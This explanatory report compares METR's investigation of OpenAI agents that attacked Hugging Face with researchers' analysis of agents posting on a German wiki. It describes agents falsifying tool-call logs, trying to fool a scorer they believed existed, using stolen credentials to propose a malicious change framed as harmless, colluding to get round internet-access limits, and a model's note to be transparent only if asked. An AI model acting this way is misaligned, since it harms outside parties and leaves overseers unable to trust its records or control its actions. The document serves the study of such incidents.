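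The researchers first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a phase of some joint project. From the larger set, they learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work.

They also learned that agents had falsified some of their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the log of a tool call doesn't match what happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. METR can't rule out subtler falsification, but it would expect to have seen some cases of intermediate seriousness if agents had falsified records on a large scale. These agents' tool call logs were a less reliable record of what they did than such logs usually are.

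Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. In each of twelve sweeps, it searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on Sol then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The researchers read selected passages themselves, mostly ones the models had pointed out.

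### A mistaken belief about the scorer

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved as intended. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the flags without using the intended weaknesses, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. METR concludes that they held back because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI ran no such check.

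Several kinds of evidence support this reading. According to their instructions, agents would fail if they used another method. They had also read the benchmark's paper and thought it described a check. They told each other that the scorer was strict about how an agent got its flag. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. METR estimated that most of the board's activity in the day and a half before the attack was aimed at making a flag look legitimate or hiding that an agent had seen it too early.

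The many agents repeating the claim add less support than they seem to, because the agents read each other's messages. For example, the agent that started the board told its successor about the strict scorer when it handed over its work. Hundreds of agents may have picked up the belief from a few agents' reading of one paper.

It is also hard to tell how sure they were. Suppose an agent already has its flag, thinks there is a probability $p$ that the scorer checks how it got it, and has a chance $s$ of finding a way to satisfy the check. If it submits the flag at once, it passes with probability $1-p$. If it looks for a way first, and submits the plain flag at the end if it finds none, it passes with probability

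$$(1-p) + ps.$$

This is higher whenever $p$ and $s$ are above zero. For example, with $p$ at 10% and $s$ at 20%, the chance of passing rises from 90% to 92%. If the agent loses nothing by taking longer, it could spend days trying to fool the scorer while only mildly suspecting that there is a check.

Agents' reasoning suggests that their confidence in passing varied. Shortly before submitting, an agent called 49903 seems to have considered both a strict scorer and one that only compared flags, and decided that its flag was good enough. Another agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run early for an experiment. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." That makes sense only if it expected to fail, although it had already seen a flag that would have passed.

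An agent that submitted a plain flag early, with plenty of budget left, would be evidence against the belief. METR didn't carefully examine what agents submitted, partly because many agents stopped abruptly on 12 July and some transcripts lack their endings. The selection of transcripts also limits the conclusion to the agents that used the board, rather than the model in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one that expected no check could have worked out its flag and submitted it without ever needing the board.

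The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning text, although a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were in the log at all. METR isn't sure why the agents showed so little interest, but suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. If so, they had less reason to write it for the scorer, and it is somewhat better evidence of what they believed.

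### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. They already had a way to get their flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would have helped them little. But records of other ExploitGym runs might have shown how the scorer judged those runs. This argument relies on the previous conclusion, because an agent that expected no check could have passed without attacking anyone.

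METR also had model readers label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
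| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so these counts give little reason to favour one motive over the other. The conclusion depends more on a separate label for each agent's primary motive, which was the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or other runs in about 30%. METR had no time to inspect the labels carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart because an agent could want another agent's transcript for its solution or for what it revealed about the scorer.

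These 100 agents joined after others had shown that the attack worked, so they may not have had the same motives as the agents that began it. The search for Hugging Face credentials started when one agent found a restricted dataset of another model's runs on a similar benchmark and thought it might be useful. JAN183411, an agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators, hoped to find earlier attempts at its own task. It reasoned that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, which sounds more like looking for a solution than studying the scorer. METR says that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

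The agents' later behaviour doesn't settle the matter. The agent that organised much of the board's work seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no link between Hugging Face and the programs in their tasks. That would make sense if it wanted the link, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Activity on the whole board fell on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR couldn't determine.

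Agents may also have joined the attack because others were doing it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One of them noted that the attack was outside its task's intended scope but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it."

A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by METR's Ajeya Cotra, suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation is compatible with METR's conclusion, since the agents could have sought information about the scorer as a means of completing their tasks. It explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, though some of those agents already thought they were unlikely to succeed.

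No experiment tested any of these explanations. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that METR couldn't query, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The experiments in METR's report all used existing records. With access to the model, researchers could restore agents to the moment before they joined the attack, show some of them how the scorer really worked, and count how many still took part. Participation should fall sharply if the agents had wanted to understand the scorer, but hardly change if they were following their peers.

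The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's plan for fuller investigations into whether an agent was willing to do worse things in different circumstances. METR acknowledges that each investigation could take weeks or months.

### Model readers that believed the agents

Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said in an article in The Indian Express that the main problem with the models' analysis was that "it was very credulous." The models often adopted the reasoning of the agents they were studying.

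In one example from METR, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The model that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had another model reader review the case, and it wrote that the first account might have overstated the concern because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board. Both readers ran on Sol, so the review was barely independent of the first account.

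The readers also missed the falsified tool calls in an early sweep for deception. In another case, a reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, told The Indian Express that the models were "a little bit sloppy". METR found no specific sign that Sol had deliberately misled the researchers, but could not rule it out.

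A credulous reader might mistake an agent's guess about the scorer for a firm belief, but people can check that reading against the messages and how the agents spent their time. A motive label is harder to check because it depends mostly on the reasons an agent gave. If an agent wrote that the attack might reveal something about the scorer, a credulous reader would record that as its motive, even if the agent had already decided to join the others. The figure of 97 out of 100 is therefore better evidence of how agents justified joining than of why they joined.

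It also makes some negative findings less reassuring. METR's sweeps found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to evade detection by humans, but a reader that accepts an agent's innocent description of a malicious change will probably miss some of the cases it is looking for.

### Public posts without reasoning text

The other group of agents posted on a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, mostly in June 2026. The researchers who found the posts, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as the Nightingale collective, published them on the website collusion.wiki. They collected about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, and believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

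| Record | METR | Wiki researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | Over 70,000 messages and files | About 18,000 posts |
| Reasoning text | In about 1,300 transcripts | None |
| Agents' actions | Tool calls, with some gaps and falsified entries | Page edits and visits |
| Task instructions | In the transcripts | Reconstructed from posts |
| Access for other researchers | Only through OpenAI | Public download |

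Anyone can therefore recheck the wiki analysis, while METR's readers have to trust what three people saw at OpenAI's offices. But the wiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters, so its record is also incomplete, and the researchers couldn't recover some deleted pages.

### What happened

The wiki researchers call their account a "best guess", but they write that they have strong reason to believe the agents were OpenAI models. Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" are weak evidence for this, because anyone can type one. The stronger evidence is that 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and that OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages usually requested the same pages within minutes.

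An outside customer running OpenAI models on that service could have produced the same pattern. The researchers argue against this because the activity was large in scale, OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked some of it for customers, and people at OpenAI visited the wiki just before the posts stopped. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on the German wiki and promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

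The researchers also conclude that OpenAI probably stopped the agents. The visits from OpenAI's addresses began on 21 June, and the posts ended abruptly the next day. Simon Willison, who summarised the findings, says that OpenAI "presumably" shut the agents down. The timing makes this likely, though the task may instead have ended on schedule. METR had far better records but couldn't explain why so many of its agents stopped at once on 12 July.

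The purpose of the agents' task is less certain. The researchers infer from the posts that the agents had to look up facts on the web within a time limit, but can't tell whether this was training or a test. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the task as probably a test of hacking ability. The posts support the researchers' reading better, because they contain questions about topics such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990. But agents looking up facts can still try to hack something along the way, and the posts don't show what OpenAI wanted to measure.

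The researchers later added ten more websites to their report. According to Axios, volunteers have not traced most of the newly found sites to any company, because they can read the posts but can't see who ran the agents. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* also includes cases where both the model and its operator are unknown. Without OpenAI's acknowledgment, or network records as good as those from the German wiki, investigators may be unable to tell even whose agents they were.

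### What the agents believed

A public post can be good evidence of a belief when the agent also acts on it. One agent warned that somebody seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name came at the end of the alphabet. The warning and the page name both suggest that the agent believed this, and the deletions show that it was right.

The agents' names are harder to interpret. Agents put dates in them, as in "OpenAIJul3Watcher", and the researchers infer that OpenAI had told each agent a different, randomly chosen date. That agent may have believed it was 3 July, or just used the date to distinguish itself from the others. The number of agents is also unclear, since one agent could use several of the 3,700 names. METR had the same doubt about the names on its board until it could match messages to transcripts.

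Reasoning text can also reveal a mistaken belief that never appears in an agent's messages. The agent that started METR's main board wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently didn't realise that the others had copied its first message.

The difference matters most for judging whether agents knew they were doing something wrong. The wiki agents shared ways around the limits on their internet access, so they knew something was blocking them, but they may have considered it either a rule or just a technical obstacle. The researchers say the agents colluded, but they define collusion as cooperating for an advantage in a way the developers didn't intend, which leaves open whether the agents knew it was wrong. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. METR could therefore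 conclude that agents often knew they were outside the task's scope, although it based this on only 10 to 30 transcripts.

### What the agents wanted

The wiki researchers infer that the agents used the wiki mainly to succeed at their tasks. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for its first question, then a long break, and then only 65 seconds for each later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that learned its next question during the break would have had much more time to find the answer. Agents did ask for upcoming questions in their posts. This is good evidence of an instrumental goal, since the behaviour fits both the task's timing and the agents' requests.

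It is a weaker explanation for why agents shared their own answers. Posting an answer took time and mostly helped agents that came later. The agents may have wanted to help, expected others to do the same for them, or followed a habit of writing up their work. The posts would look similar in each case. The collusion.wiki researchers say the missing reasoning text would probably provide much more evidence about the agents' motivations and strategy.

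METR did have that text, and found agents that described their help as altruistic when it did nothing for their own task. The text helped, but the agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face were still hard to separate, even with the full reasoning of 100 of them. The wiki researchers might therefore learn more from the missing text about what the agents believed than about why they cooperated.

OpenAI's disclosures raise the same difficulty for outsiders. Garfinkle (2026), in *'Be transparent only if asked'*, discusses six incidents that OpenAI made public later in September. In one, a model in training left a note telling its future self to be transparent only if asked. OpenAI says such notes were meant to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. The wording fits that explanation, but the model could also have been trying to keep its reports short. To choose between these explanations, outsiders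 would need the model's reasoning around the note and a record of what it left out of its later reports.
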